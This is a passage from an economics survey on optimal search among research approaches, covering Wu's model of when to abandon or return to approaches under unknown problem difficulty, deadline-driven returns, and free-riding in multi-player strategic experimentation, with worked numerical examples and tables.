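So far the list of approaches has been fixed, but researchers who run out of promising ones can usually think of another at some cost. Wu first analyzes this case with a known breakthrough rate λ, as a benchmark for the harder problem with unknown difficulty. The player can pay c at any time for a new approach, which is good with probability p0 independently of the others. A breakthrough yields a payoff of 1 and ends the search. The player starts only if c is below p0·λ/(r + λ), the expected discounted payoff from working on one approach forever.

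The problem renews itself each time the player pays for a new approach. Let W be the value of the search at the moment of deciding to buy one, and suppose the player works on each approach for K units of effort before buying the next. Then

W = -c + p0·[λ/(r + λ)]·(1 - exp(-(r + λ)K)) + exp(-rK)·S(K)·W.

The first term is the cost, the second is the expected discounted prize from this approach, and the third is the value of starting again if it fails.

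The best threshold, which Wu calls K*, follows from comparing the old approach with a new one at the moment of switching. Another instant of work on the old approach brings the prize with probability λp·dt, which gains 1 - W, and it postpones the new start, which loses rW·dt. The two balance when λp(1 - W) = rW, or

W = λp(K*)/(r + λp(K*)).

The two equations together determine K*. Wu writes the left-hand side as an equivalent infinite sum over successive approaches.

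Wu's example has p0 = 0.75, λ = r = 1 and c = 0.2. With x = exp(K*), the equations reduce to 0.2333x² - 2.6x + 0.5 = 0, so x ≈ 10.95 and K* ≈ 2.39. The player works on an approach for about 2.39 years and gives it up when the belief that it is good has fallen from 0.75 to about 0.215. The player abandons about 9% of good approaches this way. At the time of switching, a new approach has a hazard three and a half times as high, and the cost c is the only reason not to switch earlier. If c were zero, K* would also be zero and the player would always work on something untried.

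Wu proves that the player tries approaches strictly one after another. Buying a second approach early would mean paying c sooner than necessary. Returning to an earlier approach is never worthwhile. After K* units of work on the second approach without success, the player has the same low belief in both, and buying a third is exactly as attractive as buying the second was. Further work on either would push its index below that of a new approach. To prove this, Wu treats every approach not yet thought of as an arm whose first pull costs c, and applies the index theorem to an infinite supply of these arms.

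| Change to the example | K* |
|---|---|
| None (λ = r = 1, c = 0.2) | 2.39 |
| c = 0.1 | 1.53 |
| c = 0.3 | 3.52 |
| λ = 2 | 1.15 |
| r = 0.1 | 2.93 |
| r = 0.6 | 2.29 |
| r = 2 | 3.24 |

Wu proves that, for all values of the other parameters, the player stays with an approach longer when a new one costs more and moves on sooner when breakthroughs come faster. As impatience increases, the player at first switches sooner and then later. A very patient player loses little by waiting for an old approach to succeed, and so delays starting a new one. Some impatience makes a quick success worth the cost. A very impatient player again delays switching, because postponing the cost has become attractive in itself. Wu connects this with psychological findings that people are most creative under intermediate time pressure, though the effect in the example is small between r = 0.25, where K* is 2.46,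 and r = 1.

### When a new approach costs time

In *Dead ends* (Sadler, 2021), the player waits for a new idea instead of paying for it. An earlier draft, Sadler (2017), sets out the model in full. While the player searches, new ideas arrive at rate γ, so the average wait is 1/γ, and the player can't work on anything until one arrives. Success pays y, and effort has a running cost that stops during the wait. As in Wu's benchmark, the player works on each idea until their belief in it falls to a fixed level, then never returns to it.

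Impatience now only makes the player spend longer on each idea, because waiting for the next one postpones every possible success. With p0 = 0.75 and λ = 1 as before, an average wait of three months and no running cost, the player spends about 1.19 years on each idea if r = 0.25, 1.32 years if r = 1 and 1.50 years if r = 2.

The two models also differ on how the size of the prize affects the time spent on each approach. In Wu's benchmark only the ratio of cost to prize matters, so doubling the prize has the same effect as halving c, which in the example shortens the time on each approach from 2.39 years to 1.53. In Sadler's model a larger prize lengthens it. A player with a small prize is willing to stop and wait for a better idea to save the cost of working, but with a large prize the loss from delay matters more. Whether better-paid researchers should switch ideas more or less often therefore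 depends on whether new ideas take money or time.

Sadler concludes from this that larger rewards can slow innovation. The expected time to success is U-shaped in the time spent on each idea. In the example, it is shortest, at 2.05 years, when the player spends 1.15 years on each idea. An impatient player with a valuable prize spends longer on each. But the curve is flat near its minimum, so even with r = 2 the extra persistence delays success by only about nine days on average.

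Researchers often go back to old ideas, and Sadler acknowledges that this seems to conflict with the model. Sadler argues that a return usually follows some new insight, which counts as a new idea in the model. That is plausible for some cases, but it makes the prediction hard to test, since almost any return could be explained this way.

### Approaches that lead to further approaches

Buying an approach and then working on it is a project with two stages. Many projects have more stages, and they branch. A chemist who finds a promising class of compounds, for example, can develop several of them, each with its own variants. The payoffs of the branches are correlated because the branches share earlier stages. Keller and Oldale (2003), in *Branching bandits*, study a search for the best outcome among many such projects. They show that a simple reservation price rule is still optimal, in which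 each available step has a price and the player compares prices, as with the boxes. A precursor of the paper, *Exploring a Branching Structure* (1994), applies the rule to research and development. The rule remains optimal under this form of correlation, but Wu points out that the result does not extend to approaches that share an unknown difficulty.

Fershtman and Pavan (2025), in *Searching for "Arms"*, treat the search for new alternatives as a branching arm with a negative payoff and give it its own index. This index depends on what earlier searches found, but not on how work on any existing alternative has gone. The player searches when the search index is higher than the index of every available alternative.

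Their model also shows how much the "never go back" result depends on an unlimited supply of equally good ideas. If the prospects of search stay the same or improve, the player never again works on an alternative that was available when a search took place. If they deteriorate, the player sets the old alternatives aside and may return to them. Suppose a laboratory has its best ideas first, so that its first design was good with probability 0.75 and later ones are less and less likely to be good. It left the first design because the second looked worth its cost, but once the second has gone long enough without success, a few more months on the first may be better than paying for a third.

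## When the difficulty of the problem is also unknown

The benchmark model and Sadler's model both assume that the player knows how quickly a good approach tends to produce a breakthrough, and in both, a player who leaves an approach never goes back to it. A chemist who has spent a year on one catalyst without success may have the wrong catalyst, or may have the right one for a reaction that usually takes ten years to get working. The main model in Wu's paper adds this uncertainty about the difficulty of the problem. In that model, the player should return to abandoned approaches repeatedly.

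As before, each approach is good with probability p0, independently of the others. The problem is either easy or hard, and the player doesn't know which, but the initial probability that it is hard is d0. A good approach yields a breakthrough at rate λ_E if the problem is easy and at the lower rate λ_H if it is hard. The other rules are the same as in the benchmark: a new approach costs c, effort is free, and the first breakthrough pays 1 and ends the search.

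In Wu's example, p0 = 0.75, d0 = 0.5, λ_E = 2, λ_H = 1, r = 1 and c = 0.1. A good approach takes half a year on average if the problem is easy and a full year if it is hard.

### Failing on one approach changes the view of another

The survival probability S(K) now depends on the difficulty. Let S_E(K) be its value at rate λ_E and S_H(K) its value at rate λ_H.

If the player has put K1 into approach 1 and K2 into approach 2 without success, Bayes' rule gives the belief that approach 1 is good:

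[d0·p0·exp(-λ_H·K1)·S_H(K2) + (1 - d0)·p0·exp(-λ_E·K1)·S_E(K2)] / [d0·S_H(K1)·S_H(K2) + (1 - d0)·S_E(K1)·S_E(K2)].

Effort on approach 2 affects the belief about approach 1, even though the two are good or bad independently. It does so only through the ratio S_H(K2)/S_E(K2), which measures how strongly failure on approach 2 suggests that the problem is hard.

In a group of 1,000 laboratories with the numbers of the example, half face an easy problem and half a hard one. After a year on the first design, 439 have had no success. The first design is good in 189 of these, or 43%. The share is 29% among the laboratories with easy problems and 52% among those with hard ones, because a good design is more likely to go a year without success when the problem is hard. All 439 then spend a year on a second design, and 200 still have no success. A larger share of the laboratories with easy problems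 succeed in this second year, so the proportion with hard problems rises from 60% to 69% among those that remain. As a result, failure on the second design raises the probability that the first is good from 43% to 45%, or 90 of the 200.

The first design has nevertheless become slightly less attractive to work on. If it is good, it is now more likely to be slow, and its expected breakthrough rate has fallen from 0.546 to 0.541 per year. Another approach's failure lowers this rate only while the first approach would have a higher hazard in an easy problem than in a hard one, so Wu's claim that the rate always falls is too strong. In the example, the condition holds until the first approach has had ln 3, or about 1.10, years of effort. After that, another approach's failure raises its expected rate.

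### Why the Gittins index fails

The index theorem no longer applies because an approach's prospects and the value of buying a new approach change while the player works on something else.

Part of the index rule still holds. For any given difficulty, the approaches are independent and the one with the least past effort has the highest hazard, so the player can rank the existing approaches without knowing whether the problem is easy or hard. The player must still decide when to buy another.

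For a known difficulty, let h(K) be the breakthrough hazard of an approach after K units of failed effort, and let

A(K) = -c + p0·[λ/(r + λ)]·(1 - exp(-(r + λ)K))

be the net payoff from buying an approach and working on it for K. Suppose every approach so far has had K. The player could buy a new one now, or put one more instant into the old ones first. The advantage of the extra instant is

φ(K) = h(K)·[1 - exp(-rK)·S(K)] - [r + h(K)]·A(K).

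The first term is the gain from doing a little old work now instead of after the new approach has caught up. The second is the loss from postponing A(K), or forgoing it if the old work succeeds first. Setting φ(K) = 0 gives the benchmark threshold. In the example, the threshold is 0.79 years per approach if the player knows the problem is easy and 1.53 years if the player knows it is hard.

A player who doesn't know has to average the two cases. The chance of reaching the point where n approaches have all had K without success is S_E(K)^n in an easy problem and S_H(K)^n in a hard one. Wu's Theorem 1 says that the threshold K*_n is the smallest solution of

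(1 - d0)·S_E(K)^n·φ_E(K) + d0·S_H(K)^n·φ_H(K) = 0,

where φ_E and φ_H are φ computed with the two rates. The player with n approaches always works on whichever has had the least effort, shares effort equally among ties, and buys the next approach when all of them have had K*_n. The thresholds rise with n and stay between the two known-difficulty thresholds. They rise because each further approach that fails shifts weight towards the hard case, in which patience pays.

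### The proof by swapping effort

Wu proves the theorem by taking a plan that breaks the rule and exchanging small amounts of effort within it until it improves.

Wu first ranks the existing approaches. If a plan puts effort into an approach that has already had more than another, Wu moves a little of that effort to the neglected approach. If the plan would have worked on the neglected approach later, Wu then gives the same amount back to the first one. For a given total effort, the chance that no approach has succeeded is smaller when the effort is spread more evenly. The altered plan therefore has at least as good a chance of success by every date as the original, whether the problem is easy or hard.

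Proving that the thresholds rise is harder. Suppose that in an optimal plan the threshold failed to rise at some point. Three further swaps show that the thresholds would then never rise again. The player would never return to an old approach, so the rest of the plan would be a series of separate decisions about when to leave each approach for good. In such a series, the player should stay longer with an approach the more likely it is that the problem is hard, and every failure makes that more likely. The thresholds would therefore have to rise, which is a contradiction.

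The date of each purchase still has to be found. Because the thresholds rise, all n approaches have had equal effort when the player buys the next one. Buying an instant earlier or later changes only a short stretch of the plan, and comparing the payoffs over that stretch gives the equation for K*_n. The equation doesn't involve the other thresholds, so each can be computed separately.

### The example, step by step

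In Wu's example, the player works on approach 1 until year 1.06, then buys approach 2 and works only on that until year 2.12. The player then divides effort equally between the two until year 2.25, when the player buys a third.

At the first switch, the player thinks the problem is hard with probability 0.60 and that approach 1 is good with probability 0.41. The expected breakthrough rate is 1.05 per year for a new approach and 0.521 for approach 1, and the cost c offsets the difference. Once approach 2 has received as much effort as approach 1, the probability that the problem is hard has risen to 0.69. The expected rate of a new approach has fallen to 0.98, while that of approach 1 is almost unchanged at 0.519. Buying a new approach is now less attractive relative to continuing with the existing ones, so the player returns to approach 1 while continuing approach 2.

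| Approaches bought so far | Effort on each before buying another | Year of the next purchase | Belief that the problem is hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.05 | 1.05 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 1.13 | 2.26 | 0.69 |
| 3 | 1.21 | 3.62 | 0.77 |
| 10 | 1.49 | 14.9 | 0.98 |

(The table's values come from solving the threshold equation directly and differ from Wu's dates by about 0.01.) After buying the third approach, the player works on it alone until it has had 1.13 years of work, then on all three together until each has had 1.21. The player keeps alternating between working on one new approach alone and working on all of them together until a breakthrough. As the player becomes nearly certain that the problem is hard, the thresholds rise toward 1.53.

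The return in the example lasts less than two months for the first two approaches, but it can be much longer. Wu also uses a case with c = 0.2 and λ_H = 0.25, where a good approach to a hard problem takes four years on average. The equation then gives thresholds of about 5.3 and 7.3 years. The player spends 5.3 years on each of two approaches in turn, then two more years on each before buying a third.

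### Does the search ever end?

If good approaches to hard problems can succeed, though slowly (λ_H > 0), Wu's player never stops buying new approaches, even if a player who knew the problem was hard would not start.

The case with λ_H = 0.25 is of this kind, since a new approach to a hard problem is worth 0.15 before its cost of 0.2. After 5.3 years on the first approach, the belief that the problem is hard is 64%, and after 5.3 years on the second it is 76%. The player then works on both for four more years without success, and the belief falls to 69%. By the start of those four years, a good approach to an easy problem would almost certainly have succeeded. So if the problem is easy, both approaches are almost certainly bad and will keep failing, but if it is hard, one of them might still work. Further failure is therefore mild evidence that the problem is easy. If the player worked on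 the same two approaches forever, the belief would fall back towards the initial 50%, at which buying an approach was worthwhile. The player therefore always becomes hopeful enough to buy again at some point.

In *Never-ending Search for Innovation* (2024), the searcher may also search for ever, even though possibly no project can succeed. Learning makes this searcher more optimistic about the projects that remain, whereas in Wu's model, failing on a new approach makes the player more pessimistic about untried ones, and only long work on old approaches reverses this.

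If hard problems are impossible (λ_H = 0), there is a limit to how many approaches the player will buy. Failure then can't be evidence that the problem is easy, because an impossible problem always produces failure. With the other parameters as in the first example, the player buys at most two approaches if each costs 0.05 and at most four if each costs 0.01. After the last purchase, the player keeps working on all of them, since effort is free.

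The result that the search never ends depends a good deal on the assumptions that effort is free and that the player has nothing better to do. In the first example these assumptions are fairly harmless. A player who knew the problem was hard would value the search at about 0.28, and uncertainty about the difficulty can't lower the value below that, so only an alternative worth more than 0.28 would end the search. With λ_H = 0.25 the result is fragile. A new approach is worth 0.30 after its cost if the problem is easy and -0.05 if it is hard, so it breaks even when the probability of a hard problem is 6/7. As purchases accumulate, the belief at which the player buys rises towards 6/7 and the value of continuing falls towards zero. At the third purchase the whole remaining search is worth only about 0.06. Any alternative with a fixed positive value, or any fixed running cost of effort, would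 eventually make the player quit. The result is therefore robust if a problem known to be hard would still be worth attempting, and otherwise it depends on the assumption that effort is free.

### Breadth and depth

When approaches are discrete, the chance of success jumps each time the player starts a new one, which makes the model awkward to build on. Wu therefore also solves a smooth version, in which the player chooses a continuous breadth x, the number of approaches started so far. Total effort by date t is t, so the average effort per approach, or depth, is t/x.

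For a known rate λ, the chance of no success by date t is

exp(-p0·x·[1 - exp(-λt/x)]).

p0 is the expected number of good approaches per unit of breadth x, so the number of good approaches follows a Poisson distribution with mean p0·x. Each good approach has succeeded by date t with probability 1 - exp(-λt/x), and the formula gives the probability that none has. When the difficulty is unknown, the overall probability is the average of the probabilities for an easy problem and a hard one, weighted by how likely each is.

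Let F(x, t) be the chance of success by date t, and let F_x and F_t be its slopes in x and t. The best breadth at each date satisfies

r·F_x = r·c·(1 - F) + c·F_t.

The left side is the loss from waiting an instant to add a little more breadth, which delays success on average. The right side is the saving from waiting, because the player pays c later, or not at all if success comes first.

When the difficulty is known, depth is constant and breadth grows in proportion to time, but when it is unknown, depth increases and so breadth grows more and more slowly. With the same numbers as in the first example, depth would be 0.44 in a problem known to be easy and 0.77 in one known to be hard. A player who doesn't know which it is starts at about 0.54 and moves gradually towards 0.77. Returning to old approaches now means steadily deepening all of them at once.

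Wu shows that the original model converges to this version as approaches become more numerous, cheaper, less likely to be good and quicker to test, and that the best plans converge too. Two numbers, breadth and depth, are enough to describe the player's situation, and Wu uses this simplification to study how an investor should reward someone whose choice of approaches the investor can't see. But the simplification holds only when the approaches are identical and have all received equal effort.

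### How far the result extends

In the main model, difficulty affects only the speed of breakthroughs. Wu also treats a more general case, in which each approach has its own breakthrough rate, drawn independently from a distribution that depends on the difficulty. Hard problems can then have fewer good approaches, so learning whether one approach is good tells a player something about the others. The theorem still holds under a condition Wu calls "difficulty requires patience", meaning that a player who knew the problem was hard would stay longer with each approach than one who knew it was easy.

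That condition can fail in plausible cases. Suppose λ = r = 1 and c = 0.1 at both difficulty levels, and 75% of approaches are good in an easy problem, which gives a known-difficulty threshold of 1.53 years. If 30% are good in a hard problem, the threshold is 1.99 years and the condition holds. If 50% are good, the threshold is 1.45 years, the condition fails, and the theorem does not apply. So the case for returning to old approaches is clearest when hard problems are those where breakthroughs come slowly, and less clear when they are those with fewer good approaches.

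Wu expects the equal-hazards rule to carry over to approaches that differ in their initial chance of being good, but leaves a full treatment to future work. The ranking of such approaches may depend on the difficulty of the problem. Suppose again that λ_E = 2 and λ_H = 1, and that one approach was initially good with probability 0.9 and has had 1.2 years of failed effort, while another is untried and good with probability 0.5. In an easy problem their hazards are 0.90 and 1, so the untried approach is better. In a hard problem they are 0.73 and 0.5, so the older approach is better. The first step of the proof fails here because it needs the same ranking in both cases.

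### Returning because of a deadline

A player may also return to an old approach because time is running out. Carnehl and Schneider (2021), in *On Risk and Time Pressure*, study an entrepreneur who must reach a milestone by a fixed date. The entrepreneur can work on an initial idea that may be flawed ("doing") or look for an alternative ("thinking"). Doing is like the uncertain approach in the exponential model, and its breakthrough is a solution worth B. Thinking yields progress at a known rate μ, but the entrepreneur must then turn that progress into a solution. The value V of the progress therefore depends on the time left and is zero at the deadline. Effort costs c per year, and there is no discounting.

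Without a deadline, the entrepreneur switches at most once, from doing to thinking. With a deadline but no cost of effort, and with progress worth as much as a solution when time is plentiful, the entrepreneur again switches at most once, but from thinking to doing, because early progress leaves more time to use it. When a deadline, two-step progress and costly effort are all present, the best plan can be to do, then think, then return to doing. Carnehl and Schneider prove that the entrepreneur never goes back to thinking after leaving it, because the value of progress keeps falling. They call the final stretch of doing a "Hail Mary", after the desperate long pass in American football.

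Their numerical example has B = 5, an initial belief of 0.75, c = 0.5, λ = 0.75, μ = 1 and V = 4.5·(1 - exp(-τ)) with τ years left. Without a deadline, thinking is worth 4 after costs. Doing is better as long as its expected gain over thinking, 0.75p·(5 - 4), exceeds the cost of 0.5, which means as long as the belief p is above 2/3. The entrepreneur reaches that belief after 0.54 years. With a deadline, the solution has three ranges:

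| Time until the deadline | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Under 1.2 years | Only the initial idea |
| 1.2 to about 4.7 years | Think first, then the initial idea for the last 1.2 years |
| Over about 4.7 years | The initial idea, then thinking, then the initial idea again |

With a six-year deadline, the entrepreneur works on the idea for about 0.27 years, looks for alternatives for up to 4.7 years and returns to the idea for the last 1.05 years. A tighter deadline can thus lead the entrepreneur to look for alternatives sooner.

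Carnehl and Schneider use the model to explain "false starts", in which founders rush to launch their first idea before researching what customers want. They prove that moving all the doing to the end would raise the chance of meeting the deadline if progress leads to an approach that is sure to work given enough time. Entrepreneurs accept the lower chance because an early success saves effort. The difference can be small. In the six-year case, the chance of success is 98.2%, compared with 98.3% with all the doing at the end.

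In both models the player returns to an old approach because the alternative has lost value, even if the old approach is no better than before. Carnehl and Schneider's entrepreneur returns once, shortly before the deadline, and would not return without one. Wu's player has no deadline and returns after each new approach that fails, as long as the search lasts. A researcher who revisits old ideas long before any deadline fits Wu's account better, although a researcher who had tried the best ideas first would do the same.

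## Several players, one shared unknown: why too little is tried

A player who works alone bears the loss from every failed trial and is the only one who learns from it. When several players face the same uncertain approach and can watch one another, each still bears the losses from their own trials, but everyone learns from them. Keller and colleagues' game isolates the effect of that difference.

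N players have the same safe alternative and the same discount rate. The approach is either good for all of them or bad for all of them, and they hold the same belief about which because everyone sees everyone's efforts and results. A breakthrough pays only the player who has it, but from then on every player works on the approach and earns g per year.

### What the players would do together

Suppose first that the players choose their efforts jointly, to make their average payoff as large as possible. Let I be the intensity of experimentation, which can lie anywhere between 0 and N. The average payoff u(p) then satisfies

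u(p) = s + max I·[b(p) - c(p)/N], with I between 0 and N.

The return b(p) and the opportunity cost c(p) = s - gp have the same form as for a lone player. Every player gets the return on a unit of effort, because everybody learns from it, but only one player gives up the safe income, so the cost per player is c(p)/N. As for a lone player, partial effort is never better than both extremes, so either everybody works at full effort or nobody works.

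At the cut-off, value matching and smooth pasting again give u = s and u' = 0. The return per head equals the cost per head when

λp(g - s)/r = (s - gp)/N,

and solving for p gives the joint cut-off

p*N = μs/((μ + N)(g - s) + μs), where μ = r/λ.

As odds, this is [r/(r + Nλ)]·[s/(g - s)]. The group behaves like a lone player whose breakthroughs come N times as fast and each pay 1/N as much.

For two players in the running example (λ = 1, r = 0.25, g = 2, s = 1, p0 = 1/2), the joint cut-off is 0.25/2.5 = 1/10, compared with 1/6 for one player. Reaching it takes ln 9 ≈ 2.20 units of effort, which the two supply in 1.10 years. They abandon one good approach in nine, while a lone player abandons one in five. They put in more total effort because both learn from each trial, but they stop half a year sooner than a lone player would.

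### When a player would rather leave the work to others

Now suppose that each player cares only about their own payoff. Let J be the total current effort of the other players. One player's value satisfies

u(p) = s + J·b(p) + max k·[b(p) - c(p)], with k between 0 and 1.

The term J·b(p) is what the player gains from the others' effort at no cost. The player's own effort is worthwhile only if its return b(p) exceeds the full cost c(p), which the player bears alone.

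This comparison leads to a more useful rule. If the return exceeds the cost, the player works, and the value s + J·b(p) + b(p) - c(p) is greater than s + J·c(p). If others are working and the return falls short of the cost, the player does nothing, and the value s + J·b(p) is less than s + J·c(p). So the best response is

- full effort if u(p) > s + J·(s - gp),
- no effort if u(p) < s + J·(s - gp),
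- any effort if the two sides are equal.

Below the myopic cut-off s/g, where effort lowers income, the right-hand side rises with J, so the more the others do, the better off a player has to be before joining in. A player's own trials remain just as informative, but the others' effort makes the player better off without them, which leaves less to gain from a breakthrough.

If the belief is 0.25 and a partner works at full effort, the right-hand side is 1 + 0.5 = 1.5. Even a player who could find out immediately and for free whether the approach works would expect only 0.25·2 + 0.75·1 = 1.25. No player can reach 1.5, so the best response is to put no effort into the approach and watch the partner. The same calculation rules out joining a fully active partner at any belief below 1/3.

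Hörner and Skrzypacz use a thought experiment to show that it is not an equilibrium for every player to follow the single-player rule. Suppose all the others follow it, working at full effort until the belief falls to 1/6. Below the myopic cut-off of 1/2, a lone player works only for the information, so a player whose partner is already producing that information can get it without working. In the running example with two players, the best reply is to stop working when the belief falls to about 0.38 and let the partner continue alone.

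### Why every Markov equilibrium is inefficient

Keller and colleagues prove that no Markov perfect equilibrium of this game is efficient, whether or not the players use the same strategy. In an efficient equilibrium, every player would have to follow the joint plan and work at full effort until the belief falls to p*N. As the belief nears p*N, the value of following that plan falls to s, because the players are about to quit. But when the N - 1 others are at full effort, a player wants to work only if the value exceeds s + (N - 1)(s - gp), which stays well above s. Each player therefore prefers to stop at some belief above p*N, so the joint plan can't be an equilibrium.

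For two players at a belief of 0.1, a year of full effort costs the player who makes it 0.8 and brings each of them an expected gain of 0.4. Together they break even, but the one doing the work loses 0.4. The individual's gain is also too small at higher beliefs. Under the joint plan, at every belief between 0.1 and about 0.39, each player would do better by holding back for a moment while the other carried on.

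Free-riding wastes part of the gain from learning together, but in any equilibrium each player still gets at least what they would get alone, since they can always ignore what the others find and follow the single-player rule.

### The symmetric equilibrium

If selfish players all use the same Markov strategy, there is only one equilibrium. In it, there is a middle range of beliefs where every player splits effort between the approach and the safe alternative, because each is indifferent between the two. Players can't switch straight from full effort to none at a single belief, because just above that belief each would want to leave the work to the others.

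Indifference means b(p) = c(p), or

λp[g - u(p) - (1 - p)u'(p)] = r(s - gp).

This equation does not contain the number of players or the others' effort. It determines each player's value throughout the middle range, once we know where the range ends.

All effort stops at the single-player cut-off p₁*, however many players there are. Where effort stops, the value is s, and just above that point it can't be lower, so the slope u' is zero or positive. Putting u = s and u' ≥ 0 into the equation gives λp(g - s)/r ≥ s - gp, which holds only at or above p₁*. The stopping point can't lie above p₁* either, because a player would then get only s at beliefs where experimenting alone would give more.

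With that end point, the value in the middle range is

W(p) = s + μs·[Ω(p₁*)·(1 - (1 - p)/(1 - p₁*)) - (1 - p)·ln(Ω(p₁*)/Ω(p))],

where Ω(p) = (1 - p)/p as before. In the running example this reduces to

W(p) = 1 + 0.25·[6p - 1 - (1 - p)·ln(5p/(1 - p))].

Each player's share of effort follows from the best-response rule. An indifferent player's value equals s + J·(s - gp), and in a symmetric equilibrium the others' effort J is (N - 1)k. So

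k(p) = (W(p) - s)/((N - 1)(s - gp)).

At a belief of 1/3, for example, W is about 1.097 and s - gp is 1/3, so with two players k is about 0.29. The share reaches 1 at a belief of about 0.41, and above that both players work at full effort. The next table shows two players who start at a belief of 1/2 and have no breakthrough.

| Belief | Each player's share of effort | Total effort so far | Years taken, symmetric equilibrium | Years taken, joint plan |
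|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.41 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 0.40 | 0.85 | 0.41 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.333 | 0.29 | 0.69 | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| 0.25 | 0.06 | 1.10 | 2.2 | 0.55 |
| 0.20 | 0.009 | 1.39 | 8.7 | 0.69 |
| 0.167 | 0 | 1.61 | never | 0.80 |

Both players start at full effort and then cut back sharply. In the drug example, each authority begins by giving the new drug to all its patients. By the time the belief is 0.25, it gives the drug to about one patient in seventeen. The third column also gives the number of years a lone player would take to supply the same total effort, since a lone player works at one unit per year. After about ten months, the pair has done less work than a lone player would have, and it never catches up.

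The entry in the last row is "never" because the players' effort shrinks faster than x, the distance between the belief and the cut-off of 1/6. The value W meets s with a slope of zero, so close to the cut-off the gap W - s is proportional to x², and so is the effort. In the running example, each player's share is about 8.1x², and the belief falls by about 2.25x² per year. So 1/x grows by about 2.25 a year, which means x never reaches zero and the players never stop completely, though their effort dwindles to almost nothing. Going from a distance of 0.02 to 0.01 takes about 22 years, and halving it again takes about 44.

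Adding players makes the slowdown worse. In the middle range, each player is indifferent only when the others' combined effort is at a certain level, which is 0.29 for a belief of 1/3. Two players therefore supply 0.29 each, for a total of 0.58, while ten supply about 0.03 each, for a total of only 0.32. The range in which players hold back also widens. Two players work at full effort above a belief of 0.41, but ten do so only above 0.48, so they start to hold back almost as soon as the approach stops being worthwhile in the short run.

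### Too little effort, and too slowly

*Overcoming Free-Riding in Bandit Games* (Hörner, Klein and Rady, 2019) describes a "double inefficiency" in this kind of equilibrium. The players stop at too high a belief, so they experiment too little overall. Before stopping, they also experiment with too little intensity, so any breakthrough tends to come late.

In the running example, working too slowly lowers payoffs more than stopping too early. Two players who follow the joint plan from a belief of 1/2 get 1.338 a year each. They would get 1.327 if they worked at full effort but stopped at 1/6 instead of 1/10, and they get 1.293 in the symmetric equilibrium. Stopping too early thus lowers each player's payoff by about 0.011 a year, and working too slowly lowers it by another 0.035, which is three quarters of the total loss. The early stop accounts for a larger share of the loss in a larger group,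 about two fifths with ten players.

| Players | Joint cut-off | Chance of abandoning a good approach, joint plan | Payoff per player, joint plan | Payoff per player, symmetric equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.200 | 1.267 | 1.267 |
| 2 | 0.100 | 0.111 | 1.338 | 1.293 |
| 3 | 0.071 | 0.077 | 1.373 | 1.296 |
| 5 | 0.045 | 0.048 | 1.409 | 1.298 |
| 10 | 0.024 | 0.024 | 1.445 | 1.299 |

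In the symmetric equilibrium, the chance of missing a good approach tends to 0.2 in every row, the same as for a lone player. A second player raises everyone's payoff, mainly because two players share the cost. The next eight add almost nothing, though they would add a good deal under the joint plan.

The loss from stopping early is harder to avoid than the loss from working slowly. *Strategic experimentation with privately observed payoffs* (Renault, Solan and Vieille, 2026) starts from a benchmark in which two players take turns choosing whether to make a trial and both see every result. If the approach is bad, every Nash equilibrium has exactly as many trials as a lone player would make. Whoever makes the last trial gets no further help, so that player makes it only if it would be worthwhile alone. And the players can't all stop while a trial is still worthwhile alone, because one of them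 would then make it. Heidhues and colleagues find that letting the players communicate through a mediator doesn't change the stopping point either.

By contrast, the slowness comes from the restriction to Markov strategies. Hörner and colleagues drop that restriction and let players respond to what others did in the past. They study a game in which players can change their actions only at regular intervals, and let the intervals shrink. With conclusive breakthroughs, everybody in the best equilibrium works at full effort down to the single-player cut-off, then stops. This gives the payoff of 1.327 in the two-player example. Keller and colleagues also find asymmetric Markov equilibria that recover part of the loss by having players take turns.

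### What the result depends on

The players free-ride because they see one another's results. If they see only one another's choices, they stay more optimistic than the failures alone would justify, because a partner who persists may already have succeeded. Renault and colleagues prove that every Nash equilibrium has at least as many trials when results are private as when they are public. In equilibria where nobody randomizes, the number of trials falls short of the joint optimum by at most two, and it is never more than twice the joint optimum.

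In the running example with monthly trials, a lone player quits after 19 failures. Two players with public results make a total of 19 trials if all of them fail, while the joint optimum is 26. With private results, there is a Nash equilibrium in which each player makes 19 trials, 38 in all, and only then reveals the outcome by continuing or stopping. Neither can learn anything from the other before then, so neither gains by holding back. However, this equilibrium relies on a questionable inference. If one player stops too early, the other takes it as a sign of success and continues forever. Renault and colleagues exclude such inferences from their main results. More trials also don't guarantee higher payoffs, because each player now learns of the other's success only after a delay.

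Hidden effort has a milder effect in the same direction. Hörner and Skrzypacz describe a model by Bonatti and Hörner (2011) in which collaborators share the benefit of a single breakthrough and see it at once, but can't see how hard the others work. When effort is visible, a player who slacks leaves the belief higher than the others expected, so the others work harder later, which partly rewards the slacking. When effort is hidden, the others don't notice the slacking, so they don't make up for it, and players work more in equilibrium. They still ease off over time but never quite abandon the project.

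In real industries, results are partly public and partly private. *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry* estimates a model of companies that can drill now or wait to learn from competitors' wells nearby. In the model, removing the incentive to free-ride would raise the industry's surplus by 52%, and perfect information flow between companies would raise it by 24%. Sharing results helps these companies even though it also makes waiting more attractive.

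The exact match with the single-player cut-off also depends on breakthroughs being conclusive. In the exponential model, a player below that cut-off can get the others to resume experimenting only by having a breakthrough, and by then the player knows that the approach is good and no longer needs their help. In *Strategic experimentation with Poisson bandits*, Keller and Rady (2010) let a bad approach produce breakthroughs too, but less often, so one success raises the belief that the approach is good without proving it. In every Markov perfect equilibrium of their game, at least one player continues at beliefs where a lone player would have given up. All of these equilibria are still inefficient, and in the symmetric one the players again slow down so much that they never reach the belief at which they would stop.

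Finally, one player's success in this game does not reduce what the others can gain. A cure found by one authority is just as useful to the other, and an oil company that hears of a strike can go on to earn as much as the company that made it. Each player can therefore benefit from the others' effort without contributing, which makes waiting attractive. Hörner and colleagues mention a model by Besanko and Wu (2013) in which firms doing research also compete in the product market. Firms in that model have an incentive to free-ride when they gain on balance from the others' research. If the first success shuts the others out, as a patent can, a player who waits risks losing the prize, and players may put in too much effort instead of too little.

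## Taking turns and reacting to the past: how far free-riding can be reduced

In the symmetric equilibrium, two players who start at a belief of 1/2 slow down so much that they never quite finish the 1.61 years of work a lone player would do. They could avoid this if one worked at full effort while the other watched. Keller and colleagues look for Markov equilibria in which each player, at any moment, puts either full effort or none into the uncertain approach.

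### Why the players have to swap roles

Keller and colleagues show that, at least when the players are equally able, there is no equilibrium in which each player works until the belief falls to a cut-off and then stops. This rules out the obvious candidate, in which player 1 works until the belief reaches the single-player cut-off of 1/6 and player 2 stops somewhat earlier and watches.

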